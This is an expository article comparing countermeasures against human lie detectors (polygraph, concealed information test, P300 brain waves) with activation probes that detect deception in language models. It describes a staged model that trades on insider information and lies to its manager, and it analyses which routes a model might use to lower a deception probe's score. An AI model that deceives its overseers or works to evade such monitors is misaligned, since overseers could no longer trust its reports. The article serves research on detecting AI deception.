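# Countermeasures to human lie detection and what they predict about deception probes in AI models

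## How lie detectors for people and for language models work

Lie detection by machine goes back to the early twentieth century. The polygraph, the best-known instrument, records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and pulse while an examiner asks questions. Newer methods record electrical waves at the scalp or the flow of oxygen-rich blood through the brain. People try to beat these machines, and psychologists have taught volunteers how to do it in experiments.

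Broadly similar detectors now exist for artificial intelligence. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every word it reads or writes. Researchers train simple classifiers, known as activation probes, to use these numbers to detect whether a model is deceiving somebody. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that such probes need little computation and no change to the model.

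If people can learn to beat machines that measure their bodies and brains, should AI developers expect models to beat machines that measure their activations? That depends heavily on what each machine measures, what the measurement is compared with, and which result counts as deceptive. The example for all the human tests is a small theft. Someone has taken a ring from a desk drawer in an office, and an examiner is about to test a suspect.

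### The comparison question test

The comparison question test is the most common polygraph test in American criminal justice. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, gave it to 192 volunteers, half of whom had just stolen an envelope said to hold one dollar. Strain gauges recorded breathing at the chest and abdomen, and electrodes on two fingers recorded the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat. A cuff on the upper arm tracked relative blood pressure, and a light sensor on the thumb tracked blood flow.

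The examiner then asks relevant questions and comparison questions. A relevant question is about the accusation, such as "Did you take the ring from the drawer?" A comparison question is about some other uncomfortable matter, such as "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?" The examiner picks it so that a denial is probably a lie. (In some versions, both sides know that the answer is a lie.) In theory, the thief should react more strongly to the question about the ring, while an innocent suspect, who can deny the theft truthfully, should react more strongly to the comparison question. The examiner scores the suspect as deceptive if the reactions to the relevant questions are larger, truthful if the reactions to the comparison questions are larger, and inconclusive if the difference is small.

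Polygraph examiners try to convince the person being tested that the machine works. Before the real test, the examiners in this experiment asked each volunteer to pick a number between 2 and 6 and then deny having picked it. They then told every volunteer that the polygraph had shown a highly distinct change at the lie. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, found mixed but somewhat favourable evidence that such demonstrations make the test more accurate.

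Researchers disagree about how well the comparison question test detects lies. An innocent person who fears a false accusation may well react most strongly to the accusation. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, reports that most researchers think the test lacks a scientific foundation, while Honts and colleagues cite consistently high accuracy in both laboratory and field. The National Research Council took a position between these, concluding that the polygraph separates liars from truth-tellers at rates well above chance but well below perfection among people untrained in beating it, at least when the questions concern a specific incident.

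### The concealed information test

The concealed information test checks whether a suspect recognises details of the crime, rather than asking whether they committed it. The examiner asks in turn whether the stolen item was a watch, a necklace, a ring, a bracelet or a brooch. If a ring was stolen, the ring is the critical item, the detail that only the thief (and the police, the owner and any witnesses) should know. The others are irrelevant items. Psychologists usually call the critical item the "probe", which is easy to confuse with the probes that AI researchers train.

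The classic form of the test needs only the electrodes on the fingers, which measure skin conductance. Skin conductance rises as part of the orienting response, a cluster of bodily changes that occurs when people encounter anything novel or significant. The word "ring" is significant to the thief, but an innocent suspect has no reason to single it out from the other pieces of jewellery. If the suspect reacts consistently more to the critical items than to the irrelevant ones, the examiner infers that the suspect knows about the crime, but not necessarily that the suspect committed it.

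This design has a statistical advantage over the comparison question test, because the examiner can calculate how often chance alone will incriminate an innocent person. With five alternatives, somebody who knows nothing and reacts at random has a one in five chance of reacting most to "ring". If the examiner adds questions about the colour of the drawer's lining paper and the name on the ring's tag, each with five alternatives, the chance of reacting most to the critical item all three times is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125. More questions also make the thief easier to identify. In the pooled laboratory studies that Ben-Shakhar reports, the gap between critical and irrelevant items averaged 1.99 standard deviations in tests with at least six questions and 1.45 in shorter ones.

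The drawback is that the police need several details of the crime that the thief noticed and remembers and that nobody has leaked. By one estimate, about 13 percent of the FBI's polygraph cases could have supported such a test. Japan's police nevertheless use the test as their standard method, about 5,000 times a year.

### Brain waves and brain scans

The P300 version of the concealed information test follows the same logic but measures a brain wave instead of sweat. The P300 is a positive swing in voltage, recorded through electrodes on the scalp, that begins at least 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and is larger when the stimulus is rare and meaningful. *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual set-up, and one of its staged crimes was the theft of a ring from a desk drawer.

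The suspect watches words appear on a screen, one about every three seconds. One sixth are critical items such as "ring", four sixths are irrelevant items, and one sixth are targets, which are harmless words for which the suspect has to press a "yes" button. The targets force the suspect to pay attention and show what a P300 looks like in that person. The suspect presses "no" for every other word, so the thief denies recognising "ring" each time it appears. The word should still produce a large P300, because it is rare and the thief knows what it means.

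A single recording is too noisy to use, so the analysis averages recordings from many presentations. Rosenfeld's laboratory decides each case by resampling. A computer draws a random set from the suspect's own recordings for the critical item, allowing repeats, averages them and measures the P300. It does the same for the irrelevant items, subtracts this result from the first, and repeats the process 100 times. The suspect counts as guilty if the mean of the 100 differences is more than 1.65 standard deviations above zero, which corresponds to 95 percent confidence that the critical item produces the larger wave. Suppose the mean difference is 4 microvolts. If the standard deviation is 2 microvolts, the mean is 2 standard deviations above zero and the result is guilty, but if the standard deviation is 3, the mean is only 1.33 standard deviations above zero, which is too few for a guilty result.

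A brain scanner can replace the electrodes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects small differences in blood oxygen, which rises where groups of neurons have recently been active. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, explain that a scanner can capture the whole brain every second or two in cubes two or three millimetres across. That is far slower than scalp recording, but it reaches deep brain structures that scalp electrodes miss. The suspect stays still in the scanner while the ring and the other jewellery appear one by one, and the analyst compares the brain activity each produces. In most of the studies Ben-Shakhar reviewed, parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active when people lied or concealed knowledge, though the findings varied even between similar experiments.

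Analysts can look for such a difference region by region, or they can train a classifier on the pattern across many cubes at once. In an early study that used a classifier, volunteers memorised 200 faces and then saw them in the scanner mixed with 200 new ones. The researchers trained the classifier on scans with known answers, and it learned to distinguish the patterns for correctly recognised faces from those for faces that the volunteer correctly judged to be new. An analyst can then run such a classifier on new scans. The result would incriminate the suspect if the classifier sorted the pattern for "ring" with the recognised items. This method is the closest of the human ones to what AI researchers do, because nobody specifies in advance what the signal looks like.

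### The activation probe

Suppose a language model manages investments for a firm. It receives a tip about an unannounced merger, buys the shares, and reports to its manager that it acted on market trends. The manager sees only the report, which looks fine. Researchers have staged this kind of insider trading and false reporting to test activation probes.

The probe first has to learn from simpler material. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe, adopted from earlier work. The researchers tell the model either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". After each instruction, they insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, for example one about the size of the blue whale, and record the activations at one layer of the model for each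 token (a word or piece of a word). They discard the last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the finished statement is true. The probe then learns to tell from the remaining activations which instruction the model was given. About 200 facts are enough to train it.

A linear probe does this with one weight for each activation. It multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write the standard version as

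P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the result can serve as a probability.

A toy model with only three activations per word shows the arithmetic. Let training have set the weights at 2, −1 and 0.5, and let the model's reply to its manager be three words long: "Market trends only." At the first word the activations are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, so the weighted sum is (2 × 0.6) − (1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4. Say that the other two words come out at 0.2 and 0.8. The average over the reply is then 0.8. With a constant of −0.5 the score is 0.3, and σ turns 0.3 into a probability of about 0.57. Moustafa and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5, and at that setting the probe flags the reply. At a threshold of 0.6 the same reply would pass. (They average the activations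 first and score the average afterwards. For a weighted sum the order makes no difference.)

A real probe does the same with thousands of activations per token. Some developers make the process a little more like an interrogation. After the model's reply, they append the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in the answer "No" for the model, and read the activations there.

The probe differs from the human tests in when the comparison happens. A polygraph examiner compares the suspect's reaction to the ring with the same suspect's reaction to something else in the same session. The developers of a probe compare honest and deceptive training examples beforehand, and the result is fixed in the probe's weights. They can also choose the threshold in advance, for example a score that only one ordinary reply in a hundred exceeds. When the trading model writes its report, the probe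 produces a single score, which is compared with that threshold.

### What the tests actually read

Each of these instruments measures something that tends to accompany lying or recognition but can also occur without either. The National Research Council observes that fear of being judged deceptive affects polygraph readings, but honest people feel that fear too, as well as anxiety about the test. Its review found that in several studies of employee screening, examiners had some success in telling deceptive people from truthful ones, yet could not reliably identify which of a person's answers were deceptive.

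*Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the P300 follows recognition and doesn't require a lie. In the experiment, 20 volunteers stole a pair of earrings from a safe box and another 20 watched a video of the theft as witnesses. The experimenters told the witnesses, who had nothing to hide, to react naturally, and they still produced a larger P300 to the earrings than to other jewellery. At the later of the two peaks measured, this difference was larger for the witnesses, at about 7.4 microvolts against 1.7 for the thieves. That doesn't mean honest people are easier to detect than liars, because the thieves had been told to suppress their reactions and the two groups had learned about the earrings in different ways. Earlier studies had found that skin conductance also responds to recognition without a lie. Murphy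 and Rissman describe a case in which people who were instructed to steal a ring but never did so were practically impossible to distinguish from the thieves.

Activation probes have the same weakness, and it is arguably worse for them. The orienting response gives psychologists an independent reason to expect a reaction to the ring, but a probe's weights reflect whatever difference separated its two sets of training examples, which may not be deception. According to Natarajan and colleagues, probes trained on pairs of instructions often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Some older classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones made errors on simple negations of their training statements.

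Lie detectors measure sweat, a brain wave, or a weighted sum of a model's activations rather than the lie itself. A subject could therefore, in principle, beat the test by changing only what the detector measures while continuing to lie.

### Hit rates, false alarms and AUROC

The hit rate is the share of deceptive cases that a test flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. For a concealed information test, the two groups are knowledgeable and ignorant people instead of deceptive and honest ones. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags everyone has a perfect hit rate. In two studies of real Israeli police cases, which Ben-Shakhar cites, the concealed information test had false alarm rates of 2 and 5 percent, about as low as in the laboratory, but hit rates of only 58 and 80 percent. The police had asked an average of about two questions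 per suspect, far fewer than researchers recommend.

Both rates move together when the threshold moves. The National Research Council worked through an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies, with a test somewhat better than it thought the polygraph could be:

| Threshold | Spies flagged (of 10) | Loyal staff flagged (of 9,990) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
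| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 80% | 16% |
| High, to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 20% | 0.4% |

With the high threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of the workforce correctly but misses eight out of ten spies. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a test detects liars when liars are rare.

Both rows describe the same test, and researchers want a measure of it that does not depend on the threshold. The usual one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one deceptive and one honest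 reply. The deceptive reply scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The National Research Council calls the AUROC the accuracy index. Its median across 52 sets of laboratory polygraph results was 0.86, for subjects with no training in beating the test. But results varied widely. Among studies with a false alarm rate of roughly 10 percent, the hit rate ranged from 43 to 100 percent. An AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which means that the detector tends to rank honest cases above deceptive ones. This happened with an activation probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained, whose AUROC ranged from 0.84 down to 0.13 depending on the kind of lie.

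### Countermeasures and the two routes

A countermeasure is anything that a subject does deliberately to change the result of a lie-detection test. This definition, which comes from the polygraph literature, excludes changes that the subject did not intend, such as a suspect's heart racing from nerves or a model's activations shifting only because its developers trained it further. Innocent people can use countermeasures too. In the experiment by Honts and colleagues, nearly half of the innocent volunteers said that they had tried something to look more truthful.

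Physical countermeasures use the body, such as biting the tongue, pressing the toes against the floor or changing the rhythm of breathing. Mental countermeasures use only thought, such as counting backwards, recalling an exciting memory or imagining being somewhere else. An examiner may be able to see or record a tensed muscle but has no such way to detect a memory. Some writers add drugs as another class.

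Every human test described here relies on a difference between two responses, so a subject can try to raise the response to the comparison question or irrelevant items, or lower the response to the item that matters. Suppose the thief's reaction is 8 on an arbitrary scale for the relevant question and 5 for the comparison question, so the test indicates deception. Raising the 5 to 11 reverses the result, and so does lowering the 8 to 2. Raising both by the same amount changes nothing, and weakening both leaves the examiner with an inconclusive chart at worst. Honts and colleagues stress that a subject must reverse the expected difference to pass a comparison question test. In a concealed information test, the thief only has to react about as strongly to the watch and the necklace as to the ring, because an innocent person shows no consistent difference.

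Most of the human evidence concerns the first route. The physical techniques in the polygraph literature mainly strengthen reactions to comparison questions. Ben-Shakhar reports that countermeasures in concealed information tests worked best when subjects created or enhanced responses to the neutral items. There is much less evidence about the second route. According to the National Research Council, people in the field widely believed that nobody could suppress a reaction to a relevant question, but its reviewers found no published study that had tested this. Brain waves may be easier to control, since two later papers cited by Murphy and Rissman reported that people could suppress the P300 to a remembered event at will.

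A probe of the kind described above compares the score of a single reply with a fixed threshold. The trading model's report contains no comparison question or irrelevant item whose response the model could raise, so the best-documented human countermeasure has no obvious counterpart. To pass, a model would have to lower the score of the deceptive reply itself, a method that the human experiments have explored least.

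## The polygraph: what coached subjects achieved

Most of the published evidence that people can learn to beat the polygraph comes from the psychologist Charles Honts and his collaborators. In experiments reported between 1982 and 1996, they had volunteers commit a staged crime, coached some of them, and then gave them a polygraph test. By their later summary, about half of the coached volunteers passed. The techniques those volunteers needed depended on how examiners score polygraph charts.

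### How examiners score a chart

In *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects With Prior Knowledge*, Rovner (1986) tested 72 men, half of whom had just stolen a ring from a secretary's desk. The scorer paired each relevant question with a comparison question and compared the two reactions in four channels: skin conductance, breathing, blood pressure and blood flow in the finger. For each channel, the scorer gave the pair a score from −3 to +3, positive if the man reacted more to the comparison question and negative if he reacted more to the relevant one.

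The examiner asked the full list of questions three times, producing one chart each time. A total score of +6 or more counted as truthful, −6 or less as deceptive, and anything between as inconclusive. If the result was inconclusive, the examiner could run up to two more charts. Three pairs of questions, four channels and three charts give 36 scores, so the total could in theory range from −108 to +108. A fairly small but consistent tendency in one direction was therefore enough for a verdict.

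Rovner left the size of each score to the scorer's judgement. In *Control Question Tests by Police and Laboratory Polygraph Operators*, Bradley, Cullen and Carle (1996) used a stricter rule for the skin response. A reaction twice as large as the one it was compared with earned one point, three times as large earned two, and four times as large earned three. For breathing and cardiovascular reactions, they gave one point to the stronger of the pair.

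Suppose the pen tracing the ring thief's skin response moves 12 millimetres at "Did you take the ring from the drawer?" and 6 millimetres at the comparison question. The reaction to the relevant question is twice as large, so the pair scores −1. Raising the comparison reaction to 12 millimetres only brings the score to 0. The thief has to raise it to 24 to earn +1.

Now suppose that the thief takes the test twice, once without any countermeasure and once biting the tongue at every comparison question. To keep the arithmetic short, let all three charts in each test come out the same. These invented scores are sums over the three pairs of questions:

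| Channel | No countermeasure | Biting the tongue |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | −2 | −2 |
| Breathing | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | −2 | +3 |
| Blood flow in the finger | +1 | +2 |
| One chart | −3 | +3 |
| Three charts | −9 (deceptive) | +9 (truthful) |

The thief's skin response is equally incriminating both times, but the examiner adds up the channels, and the two cardiovascular channels now outweigh it.

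### Why staying calm does not produce a pass

Relaxing doesn't change the thief's score if it halves every reaction. The pen moves 6 millimetres at the relevant question and 3 at the comparison question, so the first reaction is still twice the second and the score is still −1. If the thief could suppress every reaction completely, all 36 scores would be 0 and the test would be inconclusive. Tensing a muscle at every question doesn't help either. If this adds 20 millimetres to each reaction, the pair becomes 32 and 26, and the score is again 0 because 32 is far less than double 26.

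*A Taxonomy of Polygraph Countermeasures* (Krapohl, 1996) also says that, on real charts, neither flat nor erratic tracings lead to a truthful verdict in a comparison question test. An experiment with propranolol, a beta blocker, is consistent with this. About 32 percent of its tests were inconclusive, while the error rate stayed low, according to *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity*, a chapter of a 1983 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment.

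An inconclusive result does little to help a guilty suspect, as Honts (1982) explains in his master's thesis, *The Effects of Simple Physical Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*. If both sides in a trial have agreed in advance to admit the result, an inconclusive one leaves the suspect where he would have been without a test, which is better than failing. In a police investigation, the detectives carry on and may look harder at the one person the polygraph did not clear.

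In principle, general calm is more likely to work against the concealed information test. As Honts points out, somebody who reacts to every item or to none will probably be judged truthful. One early experiment suggested that calm did work, with only 3 of 11 guilty subjects scored as deceptive after taking the tranquilliser meprobamate. But according to the National Research Council, another group of researchers found no effect when they repeated the experiment with the same dose and a different staged crime. They also found no effect for diazepam (Valium) or propranolol.

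### The coached experiments

The first experiment in the series was nearly a failure. For his thesis, Honts assigned 48 psychology students to four groups of twelve. One group was innocent, and the other three stole an examination paper from a desk. One guilty group received no training. An assistant taught the other two how the comparison question test works and told them they could pass only by reacting more strongly to the comparison questions than to the relevant ones. One group was told to do this by lightly biting the tongue, the other by pressing the toes against the floor. The training took at most 15 minutes. About a week later, an experienced examiner tested everyone, and any student he judged truthful earned double course credit.

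Only one of the 24 trained students passed, and his or her score was far out of line with the rest of the group. None of the 12 untrained thieves passed. The examiner used a scoring system that required more than 12 points in either direction for a verdict, which helps to explain why 42 percent of all the tests were inconclusive. The average scores by channel show how far the training got. They leave out five trained students who did not follow their instructions, and the totals here are simply the sums of the three channels:

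| Group | Breathing | Skin resistance | Blood flow in the finger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | +1.83 | +0.25 | −0.42 | +1.66 |
| Guilty, untrained | −1.08 | −6.42 | −4.92 | −12.42 |
| Guilty, biting the tongue | −0.33 | −4.00 | −1.78 | −6.11 |
| Guilty, pressing the toes | −1.30 | −7.40 | −2.80 | −11.50 |

The students who bit their tongues scored roughly halfway between the untrained thieves and zero. Those who pressed their toes scored almost the same as the untrained thieves. Neither group's difference from the untrained thieves was statistically significant.

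Honts also measured the reactions directly, without relying on an examiner's scores. The pulse in the finger shrinks when a person reacts. In the untrained thieves, it shrank more at the relevant questions than at the comparison questions. In both trained groups, it shrank about equally at both, a statistically significant change. Breathing showed a similar tendency that fell just short of significance. Skin resistance, which provided most of the incriminating evidence, hardly responded to the training. So the students added a reaction at the comparison questions in one or two channels, but they didn't remove the reaction at the relevant questions. This made the two reactions similar, but the students needed to react more strongly to the comparison questions.

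For the next experiment, the researchers made the training more thorough. Honts and Hodes (1983), in *The Detection of Physical Countermeasures*, describe a study of 57 students in three equal groups: innocent, guilty and untrained, and guilty and trained. The trained students now bit their tongues and pressed their toes at the same time. They had up to 30 minutes of instruction, went through a practice examination with similar questions, and were encouraged to rehearse at home. This time 42 percent of them passed, leaving out inconclusive results. That last condition matters in a group of 19. Eight passes out of 19 make 42 percent, but so do five out of 12 with seven inconclusive tests, so the share of all trained students who passed may have been lower. (Honts, Hodes and Raskin apparently published these two experiments together in 1985.)

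The researchers changed so much at once that it is hard to say which change made the difference. They also added a blood pressure cuff, after a polygraph expert had suggested that examiners might have missed the countermeasures in the first experiment because there was no cuff. The cuff may also have helped the thieves, by giving them another cardiovascular channel to influence.

The highest figure in the series comes from an experiment by Honts, Raskin and Kircher. According to the chapter *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity*, 78 percent of the guilty subjects who used physical countermeasures were wrongly classified as truthful. The figure seems to come from an early account of the study that the three published in 1987. The chapter doesn't give group sizes or explain how inconclusive tests were counted, so the number deserves less weight than the others. The chapter also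 says that subjects beat the polygraph in the 1982 experiment, which is hard to reconcile with one pass in 24.

*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (Honts et al., 1994) reports the largest experiment, with 120 people recruited from the general community instead of a psychology class. Twenty were innocent and 100 were guilty, and 80 of the guilty learned one countermeasure to use during the comparison questions: biting the tongue, pressing the toes to the floor, or counting backward by sevens. Each technique enabled about half of its users to beat the test, and the effects were strongest in the cardiovascular measures. With 80 trained people, the overall success rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

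Pressing the toes achieved almost nothing on its own in 1982 but worked for about half of the people who tried it in 1994. The success of counting backward is more surprising, since it involves no pain or muscular effort. The technique only has to produce a bodily reaction at the right moment, so it doesn't need to be specific to lying.

Two years later, the same approach worked against the concealed information test. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996), Honts, Devitt and colleagues tested 40 people after a staged crime and offered them money if the test judged them truthful. They taught some of those who knew the details of the crime to press their toes or count backward by sevens. Both methods reduced the test's accuracy, toe pressing more than counting. The researchers concluded that the test has "no special immunity" to countermeasures.

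Only people with something to hide can use this countermeasure, for a reason given in the National Research Council's notes. An innocent person can usually work out which questions in a comparison question test are about the crime, but in a concealed information test they don't know whether the thief took the ring or the necklace, so they can't choose which items to react to.

In 2001, Honts and colleagues estimated that expert training worked about half the time on both kinds of test. Success rates ranged from one in 24 after fifteen minutes of coaching to a reported 78 percent. Half is still far more than among the untrained thieves of 1982, none of whom passed. People who only read about the test or improvised had no similar success. Krapohl reports that practising examiners generally dismissed physical countermeasures as crude, ineffective or easy to detect. He thought the experiments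 with coached subjects should be taken more seriously, because expert training combined with practice had reduced detection to the level of chance.

### Counting, imagery and hypnosis

Other research offers weaker evidence that mental countermeasures work. The National Research Council found the results inconsistent. Kubis in 1962 and Wakamatsu in 1987 presented data suggesting that some mental techniques reduce the test's accuracy. Elaad and Ben-Shakhar reported relatively weak effects in 1991, and Ben-Shakhar and Dolev confirmed this in 1996. Timm's 1991 study of posthypnotic suggestion found no benefit.

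Kubis also had subjects tense their feet during a simple concealed information test, in which the examiner tries to find out which number a person has picked. The examiner's success rate fell from 75 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. When a researcher named More repeated the experiment exactly, the examiner identified 95 percent of the numbers whether or not the subjects tensed their feet. An effect that large should appear again in an exact repetition, so Kubis's result probably deserves little weight.

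In 1980, Dawson tested actors who seemed well suited to mental countermeasures because they were trained in the Stanislavsky method, which uses personal memories to recreate an emotion. He offered them five dollars for passing, but told them only to appear innocent. The examiner caught every guilty actor whose test was conclusive. In his thesis, Honts objects that the actors knew nothing about the structure of the test, and that nobody asked them afterwards when or how consistently they had used their technique. An actor gains nothing under the scoring rules by calling up a calming memory at every question. The volunteers who counted backward in 1994 probably had much less control over their emotions than the actors, but they had been told exactly when to start counting.

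Repetition also makes imagery less effective. Krapohl notes that a vivid memory causes a weaker reaction each time it is used, and that a polygraph session usually produces three to seven charts, each with several relevant and comparison questions. Counting backward by sevens may hold up better because the subtraction takes effort every time, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

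Two experiments tried to train people to control their skin responses, with opposite results. In 1960, Lykken taught secretaries, medical students, psychologists and psychiatrists how the concealed information test works. They practised producing skin responses while watching their own readings, and he offered them ten dollars for beating the test. The test identified all of them. In 1978, Corcoran, Lewis and Garver trained people to dampen their skin responses. One group used hypnosis, and the other used biofeedback, in which people learn to control their bodily readings by watching them. Both groups became harder to detect. Honts considers this result unreliable because the researchers gave biofeedback to the people who had been easiest to detect in a first test. People picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time, even without training.

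The studies also disagree about which bodily measures countermeasures affect most. In the experiments by Honts and his collaborators, the skin response was the hardest to change in 1982, and the cardiovascular measures showed the largest effects in 1994. The failure of Lykken's coached subjects fits that pattern, because he recorded only the skin response. Yet the National Research Council, citing Kubis and the two studies involving Ben-Shakhar, reports evidence that mental countermeasures work particularly through the skin response. The council complains that researchers rarely stated beforehand why a technique should affect a particular measure, which makes the disagreement difficult to settle.

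### The National Research Council's objections

The National Research Council accepted in 2003 that some fairly easily learned countermeasures can make a deceptive person appear truthful, but it was much less sure what the experiments imply outside the laboratory. All of them used staged crimes, and in most of them experimenters or research assistants acted as the examiners. The subjects had little at stake, such as extra course credit for students in the early experiments, and none risked losing a job or going to prison. In a real examination the suspect is more motivated, but so is the examiner, who is often a skilled interrogator hoping for a confession. The council thought the experiments could overstate or understate the effect of countermeasures.

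The council's most serious complaint was that it knew of no open research on subjects who were both highly motivated and extensively trained, the people who matter most to a security agency. Honts and colleagues write that they designed their coaching to imitate hostile intelligence officers preparing an agent, but their subjects had only half an hour with a research assistant. A foreign intelligence service could rehearse an agent for months. The council thought it reasonable to expect that such services would try, but it could not tell from the research whether the training would work or how long it would need to take. Classified studies might exist, but nobody had told the council of any, even in a classified briefing that some of its members attended.

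It also criticised researchers because most had counted how many people passed without checking whether biting the tongue or counting backward had the intended effect on the body. If half the coached subjects fail, it would help to know whether their countermeasure produced no reaction, produced one in too few channels, or came at the wrong question. Honts's thesis is one of the exceptions. It explains that students failed because they equalised their reactions without reversing them, which is more informative than its pass rate. Ben-Shakhar's later finding about neutral items provides part of the answer for concealed information tests.

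Finally, the council wanted confirmation from other laboratories, because Honts and his collaborators had produced most of the evidence that countermeasures work. The polygraph studies it reviewed from other laboratories had mixed results at best. A year later, Rosenfeld's laboratory provided some independent support using a test that records brain waves. Its subjects used the same basic strategy of deliberately reacting to the items that should not matter.

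## P300 brain-wave tests: making the irrelevant items matter

David Lykken, who developed the concealed information test, argued in 1998 that a version based on brain waves would probably withstand countermeasures. The signals come only a few hundred milliseconds after each item, he wrote, and nobody had yet shown that people can alter them at will. A thief who reads the word "ring" has little time to change his reaction to it.

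Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that Lykken had overlooked a large literature on the voluntary control of brain waves. But their own countermeasure didn't depend on such control. They gave the thief something to do only when words other than "ring" appeared.

The question had some practical urgency. Laboratory studies were reporting accuracies of 85 to 95 percent for P300 tests, and one developer trying to sell the method claimed 100 percent. But the only published field study had found accuracy close to chance.

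### A secret task for each irrelevant item

In the usual test, "ring" stands out because it is rare and most of the other words mean nothing to the thief. Suppose the thief secretly presses a finger against one leg at "watch" and wiggles a toe at "necklace". These movements are too small to see and, unlike biting the tongue, they don't need to hurt or raise the thief's blood pressure. They work because the thief has to recognise "watch" and "necklace" as signals to do something, which makes those words meaningful too and leaves "ring" as one meaningful word among many.

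In the first experiment, 33 psychology students formed three groups of 11: innocent, guilty, and guilty with the countermeasure. Students in both guilty groups stole either a ring or a list of grades. Each test mixed six details of the crime, the critical items, with 24 irrelevant items and six targets. The irrelevant items fell into six categories, such as jewellery or animal names, and the countermeasure group learned a different secret act for each of five categories. They pressed the left forefinger or middle finger, wiggled the left or right big toe, or imagined the experimenter slapping them in the face. They did nothing for the sixth category, on the theory that its words would stand out as the only irrelevant ones requiring no act.

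The test flagged 9 of the 11 untrained thieves (82 percent), 2 of the 11 trained ones (18 percent) and 1 of the 11 innocent students (9 percent). The researchers required 90 percent confidence to flag someone here, instead of their usual 95. On average, the trained thieves' brain waves looked much like those of innocent people, with a clear P300 to the targets and smaller, nearly identical waves for the critical and irrelevant items.

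The paper understates how strong this result is. Using Fisher's exact test, it reports p = .08 for the difference between 9 out of 11 and 2 out of 11, which would miss the usual .05 standard. The correct value is about .009. The P300 test flagged 11 of the 22 thieves, and there are 705,432 ways to choose 11 people out of 22. In 6,294 of them, at least nine of the chosen people come from the same group, so a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of 6,294/705,432 if the countermeasure did nothing. The manuscript that Rosenfeld and colleagues completed in September 2003 also has .08, so the error didn't arise in typesetting. They may have dropped a zero. The size of the effect is still uncertain because the groups are small. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 48 to 98 percent for the untrained thieves and from 2 to 52 percent for the trained ones.

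A second analysis of the recordings compared the shapes of the waves instead of their sizes. It counted a suspect as guilty if the wave for the critical items correlated better with the wave for the targets than with the wave for the irrelevant items. This method flagged 6 of 11 thieves (54 percent) in each group and no innocent students. The equal rates are weak evidence that it resists the countermeasure, because it missed 5 of the 11 thieves who weren't trying to evade it. In at least four of those five, the P300s to the critical items and to the targets seem to have peaked at different times, which lowers the correlation.

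### The third week

The second experiment used a simpler test with one critical item (the subject's date of birth), one target and four irrelevant items. Fourteen advanced students from a laboratory class took the test once a week for three weeks. In the second week, they used a finger press, a toe wiggle and the imagined slap for three of the irrelevant items and did nothing for the fourth. In the third week, the experimenters told them to stop using the countermeasure and respond as they had in the first week.

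| Week | Countermeasure | Flagged by size of P300 | Flagged by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, not yet taught | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| 2 | Secret acts at irrelevant items | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| 3 | None, by instruction | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

The correlation method did no better than the other method this time, so its stable result in the first experiment probably did not reflect real resistance to countermeasures.

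In the second week, the students' reaction times revealed the countermeasure. They had to remember which act belonged to which item before pressing the "no" button, and most of them took more than twice as long as before to respond to the irrelevant items. The longest response time in week 1 was shorter than the shortest in week 2. In the third week, reaction times returned to their original level. This is good evidence that the students had stopped using the countermeasure, as they also said in interviews, but it meant that an examiner would have seen nothing unusual in their reaction times. The five students whom the size method missed had a large P300 to the target and almost none to their own birth date, and they responded faster than most of the class.

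Nobody knows why the effect lasted. Boredom with the test is an unlikely explanation, because the method still flagged 9 of 10 people in a comparison group who took the test three times without learning the countermeasure. But the method missed 5 of the 12 trained students and 1 of the 10 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .16). The brain waves are better evidence, because the P300 to the birth date was significantly smaller in week 3 than in week 1 among the trained students but not in the comparison group. In an earlier pilot study, 7 of 13 people also produced an innocent pattern in the third week.

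The target's P300 had recovered completely by week 3, which suggests that the irrelevant items no longer had the meaning that the students gave them. If they had kept it, the target should also have stood out less.

In week 2, the countermeasure raised the response to the irrelevant items only slightly, but it shrank the P300s to the birth date and the target a good deal. The birth date was probably no longer rare as a meaningful item, since nearly every item now required the students to do something. The students had therefore lowered the incriminating response by changing what the other items meant to them, without trying to control the response itself.

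### Why counting backward failed

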